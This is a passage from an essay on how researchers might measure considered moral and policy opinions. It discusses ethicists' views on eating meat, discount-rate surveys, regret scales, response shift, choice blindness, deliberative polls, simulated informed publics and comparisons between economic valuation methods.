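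*Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat* (Schwitzgebel, 2009) describes a survey that Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust sent to ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers. The difference could come from studying ethics or from who chooses to study it. *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) reports that 78 per cent of respondents who never ate mammals rated the practice as bad, compared with 32 per cent of those who sometimes did. Some people presumably gave up meat because an argument persuaded them, while others may have rejected the argument because they liked meat.

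Temperament may matter as well as values. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, tested whether expertise removes the influence of personality on judgments about free will. Their results suggest that it doesn't, since extraversion still predicted some of the experts' judgments. If a field attracted a disproportionate share of extraverts, its average opinion could differ from the public's for that reason alone.

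To separate selection from learning, researchers could survey students before they choose their courses and keep surveying them for years. If future ethicists were already 15 points more opposed to eating meat than their classmates at eighteen, that would suggest selection, whereas becoming more opposed only later would suggest learning. The researchers would also have to follow students who left philosophy, because a study of only those who stayed would miss people who lost interest in animal ethics after deciding that there is nothing wrong with eating chicken.

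The 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys both included a question on whether people can know anything a priori, meaning without relying on experience. The share who said yes rose from 71.1 to 74.8 per cent in comparable departments, but fell from 73.9 to 71.5 per cent among people who answered both times. These changes are small, but they can differ in direction when new people join the departments. The question about eating animals was new in 2020, so no such comparison is possible for it yet.

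A randomized experiment can answer part of the question more quickly. In Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's study of philosophy classes, students didn't choose their topic, so selection can't explain why those who studied meat ended up 14 points more opposed to factory-farmed meat. Teaching can therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between ethicists and other philosophers. But the students had read only one side, and a long education can be one-sided too. A doctoral student who needs a reference from her supervisor also has reasons to agree with him besides his arguments. Even if researchers followed students for years and found that their views changed, they would still have to find out why.

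### Two panels and one discount rate

Economists and philosophers have different training and probably attract different people, so agreement between them should be informative. One group of researchers has surveyed both about the social discount rate, the rate at which a government should reduce the value of future benefits when comparing them with present ones. At 2 per cent a year, a benefit of £100 a century from now counts as about £14 today, and at 4 per cent it counts as about £2. The choice of rate therefore greatly affects how much a government should spend on preventing climate change.

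*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts, mainly economists. They disagreed about the best discount rate and how to work it out, but more than three quarters found 2 per cent acceptable. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) later compared economists with philosophers and put their main finding in the title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

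A standard formula called the Ramsey rule shows how this can happen. It sets the discount rate at

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the rate at which we discount people's wellbeing merely because it comes later, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The term η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, a person who is 1 per cent richer gets about 2 per cent less value from an extra pound. Both δ and η involve value judgments, while g is a forecast. Most of the experts Drupp and colleagues surveyed did not simply follow this rule, but it is enough to show the problem.

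Suppose one panel sets δ at 1 per cent and η at 1, because its members think later wellbeing counts for slightly less. A second panel thinks wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs, but cares more about inequality between rich and poor generations, so it sets δ at zero and η at 2. These invented values give the following rates.

| Growth per year | First panel's rate | Second panel's rate |
|---|---|---|
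| 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 3% | 4% | 6% |

If both panels expect growth of 1 per cent, they agree exactly on the discount rate. This gives some reassurance to a government that only needs a rate, since it can adopt 2 per cent without settling who is right about future people. The agreement would be more reassuring if the two groups had reached their views separately. Philosophers who work on discounting have probably read the economists, and the two surveys shared organisers, so the results are not fully independent.

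The panels' agreement on the rate doesn't validate either panel's values. They contradict each other about whether a person's wellbeing matters less because she will be born later, so they can't both have found the view that reflection would lead everyone to, and their agreement doesn't show which of them is closer. To compare their values, a researcher would have to ask about δ and η separately, just as she would have to ask Ruth about wrongness as well as about a ban. The researcher could also ask both panels to assume a century without growth. The first would then count the £100 as about £37, and the second would count it in full.

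## What can people's later judgments of their own choices show?

Suppose Ruth gives up meat. Five years later, a researcher could ask whether she regrets the decision. If she has also come to think that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, he could ask whether that change of mind was for the better. Because she has lived both ways, he could ask which she prefers. Or he could ask her every year whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and see whether her answer stays the same. This last method doesn't ask her to judge the past, but political scientists have often treated stable answers as a sign of a considered opinion.

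A person's answers to these questions can conflict. Ruth might be glad she gave up meat, since her cholesterol fell, yet see nothing wrong with eating it. Or she might be sure eating meat is wrong and still say she enjoyed her old life more.

### Asking about regret

Health researchers often measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale. According to PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, patients think of one past decision and rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree): the decision was right, they regret it, they would choose the same again, the choice did them a lot of harm, and the decision was wise. *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy* explains the scoring. Researchers reverse the ratings for regret and harm, subtract 1 from each rating, multiply by 25 and take the average. Scores range from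 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret).

*Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) reports tests of the scale in four groups of patients. People who were more satisfied with their decision had lower regret scores, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.60. The correlation with overall quality of life was only about −0.25, which suggests that the scale measures more than how well a person's life is going. But the same patients rated both their regret and their satisfaction, so a wish to feel good about the decision could have influenced both ratings.

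Suppose Ruth agrees with the three favourable statements and disagrees with the other two, but none of her answers is strong. Her score is 25. This counts as mild regret in the weight-loss surgery study, but as clinically significant regret in *Decision regret after partial nephrectomy for benign small renal masses* (Nalagatla, Asif and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 study surveyed 58 people who had had part of a kidney removed because of a growth that turned out to be harmless. Sixteen scored 25 or more, but only three agreed that they regretted their choice. Nearly 88 per cent still thought that surgery had been right, which is reasonable if they were judging the decision by what they knew when they made it.

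Regret also mixes a feeling with a judgment. *The Regret Elements Scale* measures the two separately, which would help with someone who misses roast chicken every Sunday but is sure she was right to give it up. The researcher would still be asking about a decision, though, and many people change their values too gradually to say when they decided to. The PhenX Toolkit advises against using the Decision Regret Scale for an ongoing process.

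### When the numbers change meaning

To measure a change of mind, a researcher could ask Ruth to rate from 0 to 10 how wrong it is to eat factory-farmed meat, ask again five years later, and subtract the first rating from the second. This assumes that the numbers mean the same to her both times. Health researchers use the term response shift for a change in a person's standards, priorities or understanding of the question that makes earlier and later ratings hard to compare.

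*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) gives the example of a prostate patient called Bill. Six months ago he rated his health 3 out of 10, and today he rates it 5, an apparent improvement of two points. When his doctor asks him to rate again how healthy he was six months ago, he says 9, because he now knows how bad the symptoms can get. By his current standards, his health has fallen by four points.

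Researchers call this second rating of the earlier state the then-test. Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, used it in a study of 171 people who had knee surgery. On one questionnaire scored out of 100, patients averaged 51.4 before surgery and 83.4 two years later. By then, they put their condition before surgery at 41.6. The improvement is therefore

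83.4 − 51.4 = 32.0 points using the original rating, or

83.4 − 41.6 = 41.8 points using the then-test.

The gap of about ten points is the estimated response shift.

A response shift can reflect a change in priorities, which may be what a researcher studying reflective values is looking for, so she can't treat it as a nuisance to remove, as health researchers do. Suppose Ruth's rating of the wrongness of eating meat rises from 3 to 7, and she now says that her old view was "really a 1". She may be using the scale more strictly, or she may have come to care so much about chickens that her earlier concern seems trivial. The then-test gives a change of six points in both cases.

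She may also have forgotten what she used to think. McPhail and Haines tested for this with 101 older hospital patients. When they arrived, the patients rated their health at 63.2 out of 100 on average. On the day they left, they re-rated their health on arrival at 45.7 (the then-test) and remembered their original rating as 47.5. If only their standards had changed, they should have remembered a rating of about 63, even though they now gave a lower one. Most of the gap could therefore come from faulty memory. But patients always answered the memory question straight after the then-test, so some may have just repeated their previous answer.

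In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) had 24 cancer patients think aloud while answering questions. At the end of radiotherapy, typically about six weeks after a first interview, the patients re-rated the week before that interview. Only 60 of their 162 new answers covered the same period as the originals and described it similarly. A 78-year-old man said his health had not interfered with his social life at all that week, but he was thinking of the time before his diagnosis.

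Marmura and colleagues accept that they cannot separate response shift from memory errors. They argue that memory isn't the main cause, because in an earlier study they showed knee patients their original scores. The patients explained how their frame of reference had changed, rather than blaming their memories or accepting the old scores as the truth. That is some evidence of response shift, but people can also give good explanations for answers they never gave.

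### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some statements were abstract principles, and others concerned current issues such as government surveillance of email. A slip of paper glued lightly to the first page carried the statements that the researchers planned to change. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had given 8 to forbidding surveillance now appeared to have given 8 to permitting it. The experimenter then asked each person to read out and explain their answers to three statements, two of which had been reversed.

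Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Fifty-three per cent argued at least once for the opposite of their original view, clearly enough that three independent raters all agreed which side they were taking. Participants missed 31 per cent of the reversals even when they had originally chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals.

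Participants had some reason to trust the paper, since it showed their own marks from a few minutes before. Someone who assumes that she meant what she marked will look for reasons to support it. Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that half the population has no real opinions on the main moral issues of the day, and suggest that the results may show a flexibility that other surveys miss. Still, if Ruth eloquently explains to the researcher why she changed her mind, her eloquence is poor evidence that the explanation is true.

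People may also remember the options in a way that favours the one they chose. Someone who chose a house with a hole in the roof over one with a wonderful view might later remember the view as belonging to the house she chose. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017), a review of research on such errors, finds solid evidence only for this kind of mix-up, and only when researchers list the features and ask which option each belonged to. The evidence is much weaker for distorted facts, invented features and selective forgetting.

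Believing that they chose an option seems to make people remember it more favourably. In some of the experiments that Lind and colleagues review, people who were assigned an option remembered it more favourably only if they believed that the researchers had picked it in their best interest. In another experiment, people's memories favoured the option they thought they had chosen, even when they were wrong about which one that was. So Ruth could remember the arguments for giving up meat as better than they were, just because she believes she acted on them. But the choices in these experiments were between things like flats and blind dates, and the review reports no delay longer than two days. The experiments therefore don't show how large the effect would be after five years of living with a choice.

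### Do considered opinions last longer?

Checking whether an opinion lasts avoids these problems with memory, because the researcher has a record of the earlier answer. Researchers also followed up deliberative polls this way. The usual reasoning is that values change slowly, so opinions that rest on values should too, while opinions people make up on the spot won't last.

Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, tested this with surveys that had questioned the same people repeatedly, 21,243 in Germany and 1,321 in the Netherlands. Everyone had answered questions about two basic values, concern for other people's welfare and desire for security and tradition. Dias called an opinion principled if it was on the side that earlier research would predict from the person's values. For example, wanting to make asylum easier to get would be a principled opinion for someone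 with a strong concern for others.

People with principled opinions were only slightly more likely to give exactly the same answer in the next survey. In Germany, 54.1 per cent of them did, compared with 51.2 per cent of people with unprincipled opinions. The difference was larger when Dias looked only at whether people had stayed on the same side of the issue. In the Netherlands, 84.4 per cent of people with principled opinions stayed on the same side, compared with 70.7 per cent of those with unprincipled ones.

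The Dutch figures show that stability is only weak evidence that an opinion is principled. If we start with a probability of 0.5 that an opinion is principled, finding it on the same side in the next survey raises the probability to 0.54. Finding that it is no longer on that side is stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 0.35.

Agreeing with one's political party made a much bigger difference than holding a principled opinion. Among Germans with unprincipled opinions, those who agreed with most of their party's supporters were 25.8 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side. Among those with principled opinions, the difference was 21.5 points. Holding a principled opinion added only 6.6 points for people who disagreed with their party and 2.3 for people who agreed with it. Dias thinks stable opinions mostly reflect people copying their parties. He acknowledges that people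 may instead have joined parties that shared values the surveys missed, though he thinks the surveys covered most of those values.

The test also depends on how Dias matched values to policies. A simple coding of this kind would make Ruth look unprincipled if she opposed a ban on factory farming only because of imports. Dias points out that people sometimes have to change their opinions to stay true to their values. A German who wants security might stop supporting higher defence spending once the government has raised it a great deal.

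All of this concerns policy opinions. Dias assumed that the underlying values hardly change, so his results don't show whether the view that eating meat is wrong is more reflective when it lasts than when it is brief. But something like party loyalty could easily make a moral view last. If Ruth's husband and friends are all vegetarians, she has social reasons to keep saying that eating meat is wrong, apart from any concern for chickens.

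### Judges who have lived both ways

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill proposed that if all or almost all people who know two pleasures clearly prefer one, that one is more desirable. To apply this to diet, a researcher would interview people who have spent years eating meat and years without it. But Mill wanted his judges to set aside any feeling of moral obligation, so they could tell us which diet they find more satisfying, but not whether eating meat is wrong. Five years without meat also would have taught Ruth nothing about how chickens live in a broiler shed.

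Mill's judges must also be able to enjoy both options, and Ruth may by now find the smell of meat disgusting. Mill knew that people can lose a capacity they don't use, and this was his explanation for why some people who have known the higher pleasures later settle for lower ones. The explanation may be right, but it also makes it easy to disqualify a judge who gives an unwelcome answer.

People adapt to what they have. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview-based and similar research with patients, found signs in ten of fourteen studies that people had changed their standards. Some patients compared themselves with people in worse health, and others lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. A patient who has done this can honestly report that she is content with a life she would once have found very hard to accept.

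The philosopher Jon Elster examined this kind of adjustment in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person has unconsciously fitted it to the options available. If Ruth had moved to a town where nobody sold meat and had then stopped wanting it, her satisfaction would be weak evidence that she was better off there.

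L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a related problem. In one example, you could become a vampire, and all your friends who have done it say it is wonderful. Their enthusiasm doesn't settle whether you should join them, because becoming a vampire changes what a person cares about. Paul thinks some real choices, such as having a first child, are similar because they teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what those people want.

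In Ruth's case, the objection is that the same thing may have caused both her new view and her approval of it. If five years among vegetarians persuaded her that eating meat is wrong, they also shaped the standards she uses to judge that change. Treating her approval as further evidence for the new view would count the influence of those years twice.

One reply is that Ruth was in no better position to judge before her view changed. She had grown up with cheap chicken, and nearly everyone she knew ate it. Her old view may have been an adaptive preference too, in which case the objection gives us no reason to go back to it.

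People also don't approve of everything they have done. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports an average regret score of 28.8 among 1,373 Canadians, compared with 13.8 in the kidney study. About half of the Canadians scored above 25. The regret scale can therefore register disapproval, which a useful measure must be able to do. But the Canadians were judging difficult decisions about their health, and pain may constantly remind them of a choice that went badly, while someone whose values have changed for the worse may have no such reminder.

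Elster offers a way to tell adaptation from learning. Suppose a man who prefers the country moves to the city and comes to prefer the city. If he would prefer the country again as soon as he moved back, his preferences are following his circumstances. A preference he formed by learning about both places should last after he moves back. Similarly, if Ruth had to eat chicken again on medical advice and still thought eating it was wrong, it would be harder to say she held this view only because it suited how she lived.

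In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew accepts that a person's values may change and asks how she should choose when they do. He proposes that she give weight to the values of her past, present and future selves and take a weighted average. Leave past selves aside for simplicity, and suppose that Ruth, before giving up meat, rates a life without it at 3 out of 10. After five years of living that way, she would rate it at 8. If she carried on eating meat, she would rate that life at 6 both now and later. With a weight of 0.6 on her present self and 0.4 on her future self, giving up meat scores

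0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.0,

which is less than 6, so she should carry on as she is. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it scores 6.5, and she should give up meat.

This is a sensible way to make a decision without letting either self overrule the other, but it doesn't show which self has reflected better. A researcher could give more weight to the better-informed self, but would first need to know whether Ruth had learned something or only got used to her new life, which is what we wanted to find out. The average is also meaningful only if an 8 from the later Ruth means the same as an 8 from the earlier one. Pettigrew discusses how to compare values across selves, but the problems with the then-test suggest that this would be difficult in a survey.

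### Designs that help

A survey of current vegetarians leaves out everyone who tried the diet and gave it up, so researchers should ask people who changed in either direction whether they approve of the change. If 90 per cent of people who stopped eating meat approve, and so do 90 per cent of those who went back to it, we learn mostly that people approve of their latest choice. If only 50 per cent of those who went back approve, reflection might explain the difference, but they might also approve less because they went back for convenience.

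The most useful people to interview may be those whose judgment goes against the way they live, such as a man who has returned to eating meat but still says it is wrong, or a committed vegetarian who has come to think there is nothing wrong with eating meat. Either could be mistaken, but neither is adapting his values to his diet, because that would have led him to the opposite judgment.

It also helps to record predictions. Before Ruth gives up meat, a researcher could ask what she expects to think in five years and which reasons for changing her mind she would accept as good ones. She might say that learning more about chickens would be a good reason, but wanting to fit in with new friends would not. Her later views can't alter this record, and if she changes her mind for a reason she accepted in advance, her earlier self in effect endorses the change too. An unexpected change is harder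 to interpret, because she may have learned something she couldn't have foreseen, or her values may have changed.

Researchers could add McPhail and Haines's memory question, ask it and the then-test in random order, and afterwards show Ruth what she originally said. In a bolder study, researchers would use the clipboard trick to show some participants a false record of their earlier answers, indicating a change of mind that never happened, and would tell them the truth at the end. If people approved of invented changes as readily as real ones, their approval of the real ones would show very little.

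The best test of adaptation would be an experiment. Researchers could pay volunteers who eat meat to give it up for six months, randomly assigning them to start either now or six months later, and ask everyone whether eating meat is wrong before the experiment, halfway through and at the end. If those who started first said "wrong" more often after six months without meat, but not after six months back on it, their answers would have changed with their diets. If the change lasted, they might have learned something, though six months may also be long enough to form a lasting habit.

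## What has been found when methods were compared on the same questions?

To test whether two methods agree, a researcher should use both on the same question, preferably with the same people. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, did this for two ways of estimating what a better-informed public would think. One was a deliberative poll. The other needs only an ordinary survey with a knowledge quiz, and respondents don't have to learn anything.

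### Simulating an informed public

The political scientists Larry Bartels, Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, and Scott Althaus developed this second method. It uses any differences in opinion between well-informed and less informed people of the same age, income and party to predict what the less informed would say if they knew more.

Suppose a survey asks whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and includes a quiz about farming. A researcher fits this equation to the answers:

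Yᵢ = a + bKᵢ + cRᵢ + dKᵢRᵢ + eᵢ.

Y is 1 if person i says "wrong" and 0 otherwise. K is the person's quiz score, from 0 to 1. R is 1 for people who live in the countryside and 0 for those in towns, and e is what the equation leaves unexplained. Real studies include many more background variables, each with its own interaction with knowledge, and usually use a curved version of the equation to keep predictions between 0 and 1.

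Suppose the researcher gets a = 0.20, b = 0.40, c = 0.10 and d = −0.50. Ruth lives in a town and scored 0.3, so her chance of saying "wrong" according to the equation is 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.32. The researcher then changes her score to 1, keeps everything else about her the same, and gets a chance of 0.60. He does this for everyone and averages the results. If 60 per cent of the sample live in towns and the average score is 0.5 in both groups, the figures are as follows.

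| | Share saying "wrong" in the survey | Simulated share at full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 40% | 60% |
| Country | 25% | 20% |
| Everyone | 34% | 44% |

The interaction term, d, lets knowledge move the two groups in opposite directions, so their changes can cancel out in the total, as they partly do here.

Althaus applied the method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, large surveys of voters. He reports in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* that the public can look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. This is partly because some social groups know less than others, and polls can misrepresent the views of those groups.

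This procedure doesn't show that knowledge would change Ruth's mind. The townspeople who know most about broiler sheds may have learned about them because they already cared about animals. If so, when the researcher assigns Ruth a perfect knowledge score, his prediction of her view also reflects their existing sympathy for chickens, and he mistakes its effect for an effect of information. Adding background variables helps only if the survey measured the right ones.

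Someone who answers every question on a survey quiz correctly is also far from fully informed. Luskin, Helfer and Sood (2016), in *Measuring Learning in Informative Processes*, point out that these quizzes cover the easiest facts, because otherwise hardly anyone would score above zero. They doubt that even people who follow politics for a living know a thousandth of everything relevant. The simulated public therefore knows roughly what the best-informed respondents know, which is far less than Railton's A+ would know.

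### Two methods and one sample

Sturgis applied the simulation and the deliberative poll to the same sample of respondents, and the two methods produced broadly similar estimates. Political awareness strongly affected individuals' preferences across a range of prominent policy areas under both methods. Many of these effects cancelled out, so overall public opinion usually changed only modestly, but it shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues.

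These results bear on an old dispute about whether it matters that the public is uninformed. Some political scientists think that people with little knowledge use shortcuts, such as a trusted party's endorsement, to reach much the same opinions they would hold if they knew more. Others make the weaker claim that individuals get things wrong but their errors cancel out. Luskin and colleagues describe and reject this claim in *Considered Opinions*. Sturgis's findings count against the first view and suggest that the second is about right for most of the issues he studied but wrong for the rest.

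Sturgis concludes that the similarity lends "some simultaneous support to the validity and reliability of both approaches". His argument is reasonable because the two methods have different weaknesses, and neither weakness by itself would make their results agree. The simulation will be wrong if well-informed people differ from others in ways that the survey didn't measure. A deliberative poll avoids this problem because it compares the same people before and after they deliberate. A persuasive moderator could distort a deliberative poll, but not a simulation based on answers people gave at home.

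Using the same people for both methods means that a gap between the estimates can't be due to differences between samples, such as one containing more farmers. But if the participants were unusually willing to be persuaded by experts, or unusually left-wing for their age and income, both estimates could be wrong about the wider public in the same direction, and comparing them might not reveal the error.

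The shared survey questions are a more serious problem. People who know a lot about a subject may also know which answers sound informed, and a weekend with experts could teach this to everyone else. Suppose well-informed people tend to say that prison doesn't work partly because they think informed people are supposed to say so. The simulation would attribute that answer to the whole public, and participants in the poll might pick it up from the panel sessions. The two methods would then agree for a reason that has little to do with reflection, so their agreement doesn't rule this explanation out.

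Two methods will also produce similar estimates if they start from the same surveyed opinion and change it only a little, even if the changes are random. Suppose support for a set of policies varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each method adds its own random change with a standard deviation of 3. The two sets of estimates will correlate at 400/409, or about 0.98, even though the changes are unrelated. The issues on which opinion shifted substantially are therefore the best test of agreement, and Sturgis found that these were a minority.

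*A different take on the deliberative poll*, a later paper on the method, notes that researchers, including Sturgis, had focused on the totals for each question and paid little attention to how a person's answers fit together. Two methods could both find that 44 per cent of people would call factory-farmed meat wrong and that 44 per cent would ban it. The two groups might be the same people under one method but hardly overlap under the other. The methods would then give different results for what most of these people think.

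In his doctoral thesis, *Political attitudes*, Sturgis (2002) goes further and concludes that uneven political awareness is likely to stop individuals and groups from achieving their interests. This assumes that people's informed opinions serve their interests better than their uninformed ones. The assumption is plausible for policies, where someone who wants less crime can be mistaken about what prison does. But the simulation holds a person's background fixed as a stand-in for her interests and values, and a deliberative poll with the usual questions doesn't measure values either. If reflection would lead Ruth to care about chickens for the first time, neither method, as Sturgis used it, was set up to detect that kind of change.

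### Did learning cause the changes?

If both methods measure the effect of information, the people who learn most at a deliberative poll should usually be the ones who change their minds. Sanders found no consistent sign of this at Europolis. Luskin, Helfer and Sood argue that the rise in a participant's quiz score is a poor measure of how much she learned, which could explain the result. Someone who answers nine of ten questions correctly at the start can gain only one mark, even if she learns more than any other participant, and people who already know a subject tend to learn more about it.

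They tested this on the Manchester poll about crime and on a 1999 Australian poll about a constitutional referendum. When they measured learning by the rise in quiz scores, its effect was small and statistically insignificant in five of six analyses. When they measured it by the quiz score at the end of the event, five of the six effects were significant and in the expected direction.

This makes Sanders's result weaker evidence against learning than it first appeared, but it doesn't quite show that learning changed people's minds, because the final score also includes what they already knew when they arrived. If knowledgeable people changed their minds for some other reason, such as being more confident when talking to experts, the final score would still predict the changes. Luskin, Helfer and Sood prove that the rise in scores can track true learning less closely than the final score does.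 In their simulations, the final score tracked learning strongly and the rise only weakly, but their model assumes that people who know more also learn more.

### When deliberation leads back to the ordinary poll

*Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* (Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane, 2018) describes a group of residents in Edmonton, Canada, who deliberated for 42 hours over six Saturdays in late 2012 and wrote recommendations on energy and climate for the city council. On several questions, the group ended up closer to the general public than when it started. The organisers recruited 66 people by random telephone calls, with quotas for age, education, views about climate change and other characteristics, and 55 were still there on the last day.

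Participants rated five policies from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) before the event, at the end, and about six months later. At the time of the last survey, pollsters asked a random sample of residents the same questions, and between 346 and 394 of them gave an opinion on each policy.

| Policy | Panel, before | Panel, at the end | Panel, six months later | Random-sample poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
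| Energy-efficient travel | 3.57 | 3.29 | 3.22 | 3.27 |
| Renewable energy | 3.69 | 3.40 | 3.37 | 3.26 |
| Cutting greenhouse gases | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.31 | 3.22 |
| Energy-efficient buildings | 3.80 | 3.69 | 3.63 | 3.36 |
| A denser city that expands less | 3.13 | 3.24 | 3.20 | 2.89 |

Support for energy-efficient travel and renewable energy fell and hadn't recovered six months later. Boulianne and colleagues identify travel, renewable energy and greenhouse gases as the three policies on which the panel's views moved towards the poll's results and ended close to them. They suggest that deliberation made people think harder about the drawbacks of policies they had at first supported enthusiastically. They also cite a one-day event on similar topics, after which support for renewable energy had fallen from 4.1 to 3.8.

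This may be right, but there are other explanations. People who agree to spend six Saturdays on climate policy may be unusually keen on it, and Boulianne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. If the participants were at their keenest when they signed up, their enthusiasm could have faded without any discussion. The public may have become less enthusiastic too. The pollsters surveyed the public only once, nine months after the panel's first questionnaire, so nobody can compare the two trends. Ratings as high as 3.69 out of 4 also have much more room to fall than to rise.

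The panel may match the poll less closely than it appears to. On renewable energy, the final gap of 0.11 was not statistically significant, but with only 46 participants, that doesn't show that the two groups agree. Judging by the published standard deviations, the real gap could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.37, and the top of that range is larger than the whole fall in the panel's support.

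If the agreement is real, it could mean that most residents already held the opinion they would reach after 42 hours of discussion, so the city didn't need the discussion for those questions. Or a poll respondent may have agreed because renewable energy sounds pleasant, while a participant agreed after weighing the cost against the benefits. Their answers would be the same until someone raised a new objection about cost. As Boulianne and colleagues say, a match or mismatch with public opinion doesn't show whether people have good reasons for their views.

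The same caution applies where the panel disagreed with the poll. The panel stayed more favourable than the public towards a denser city, one of the most contentious of the five policies, but most of that gap existed before anyone had deliberated. The panel's average rose only from 3.13 to 3.20 over the study, a difference that chance could easily explain. Boulianne and colleagues, however, see the gap as a sign of what deliberation can add, because participants had time to learn how density affects energy use.

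### Thinking alone before talking

Deliberative polls combine reading, private thought and discussion, so a before-and-after comparison can't show which of them changed people's opinions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, separated private thought from discussion. They had 1,173 Americans each read a short neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Participants rated the policy from 1 to 7, then spent seven minutes on a randomly assigned task: watching an unrelated video, writing answers to questions that encouraged reflection, or talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and help them examine what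 they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Participants then rated the policy again, discussed it by text in groups of three, and rated it a third time.

The main aim was to improve the discussions, which were of higher quality after the chatbot conversations, but the ratings are more useful for comparing methods. Before the discussion, ratings had moved by an average of 0.42 points in either direction among people who talked to the chatbot, 0.30 among those who wrote their reflections, and 0.24 among those who watched the video. The video was unrelated to the policy, so most of the 0.24 is probably people answering the same question slightly differently the second time. Compared with the video, the chatbot added about 0.18 points of movement and writing added about 0.06.

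The discussion shifted ratings by another 0.55 points in the chatbot groups and 0.70 in the video groups. Over the whole experiment, the average shifts were nearly the same, at 0.73 for the chatbot, 0.76 for writing and 0.79 for the video. Li and colleagues infer that people who talked to the chatbot had already done some of their reconsidering before the discussion. They suggest that reflection may let people imagine part of a discussion before they have it.

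People can move equally far and still reach different views, since someone who goes from 4 to 5 has moved as far as someone who goes from 4 to 3. But Li and colleagues report that the direction of change did not differ between the conditions. On average, participants became more opposed to facial recognition and to the Medicaid requirement, by about a third of a point each, and hardly changed on broadcasting. This is some evidence that adding private reflection doesn't alter the views people reach through discussion.

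These results don't show whether private reflection alone would lead people to the same place, because everybody also had a discussion. A strong effect of discussion could bring people together however differently they had reflected. Some changes also seem not to have lasted. In the chatbot groups, the average movements before and during the discussion add up to 0.97, but the overall movement was only 0.73, so some people must have moved back towards their first answer. The same happened in the video groups, where the two stages add up to 0.94 and the overall movement was 0.79.

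A better comparison is between the chatbot group's second rating, given after reflecting but before talking to anyone, and the video group's third rating, given after talking but without the reflection exercise. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, so if their average views of facial recognition matched at those two points, private reflection and discussion would have separately led to the same result. The comparison would still not show the effect of information, because the first rating came after the briefing. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study of citizens' juries in which attitudes changed more while people were gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussions.

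Different methods of private reflection also gave different results. Before the discussion, people who had written down their thoughts held slightly more extreme views than people who had watched the video, and rated their own understanding of the policy lower. The chatbot conversation covered much the same material as the written questions but did not lower people's rating of their understanding. A researcher checking a deliberative poll against private reflection would have to specify which kind.

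### Which pairs have researchers compared?

Sturgis compared a deliberative poll with a simulation, Boulianne and colleagues compared deliberation with an ordinary poll, and Li and colleagues compared opinions before and after people talked. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and other academics the same moral cases, and the surveys on discount rates covered economists and philosophers. None of these comparisons included a retrospective measure. In Edmonton, for example, the follow-up survey showed that the lower support for renewable energy had lasted, but it didn't measure whether participants thought the change was for the better.

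Two methods can be made to agree by telling the participants in one what the other found. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference* reports that voters' opinions on several policies shifted when they learned what such a conference had concluded. Sharing results this way could be a cheap way to spread the benefits of deliberation. But if someone calls factory-farmed meat wrong because they read that a panel did, their answer provides no evidence beyond the panel's own.

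### A longer record in economics

Economists have compared two ways of measuring value since the 1960s. Contingent valuation means asking people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as cleaner air. Revealed preference means working out its value from what people do. For example, anglers who drive three hours to a lake show that a day there is worth at least the petrol and the time, and buyers who pay more for houses on quiet streets show what quiet is worth to them.

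Carson, Flores and colleagues (1995), in *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies*, collected 83 studies that valued essentially the same good both by asking people what they would pay and by inferring it from their behaviour, giving 616 comparisons. They divided each stated value by the inferred one, so a ratio of 1 means exact agreement. In one study, people said they would pay $4,650 more for a house outside the Los Angeles earthquake zone than for one inside it, while house prices implied a difference of $5,920, a ratio of 0.79.

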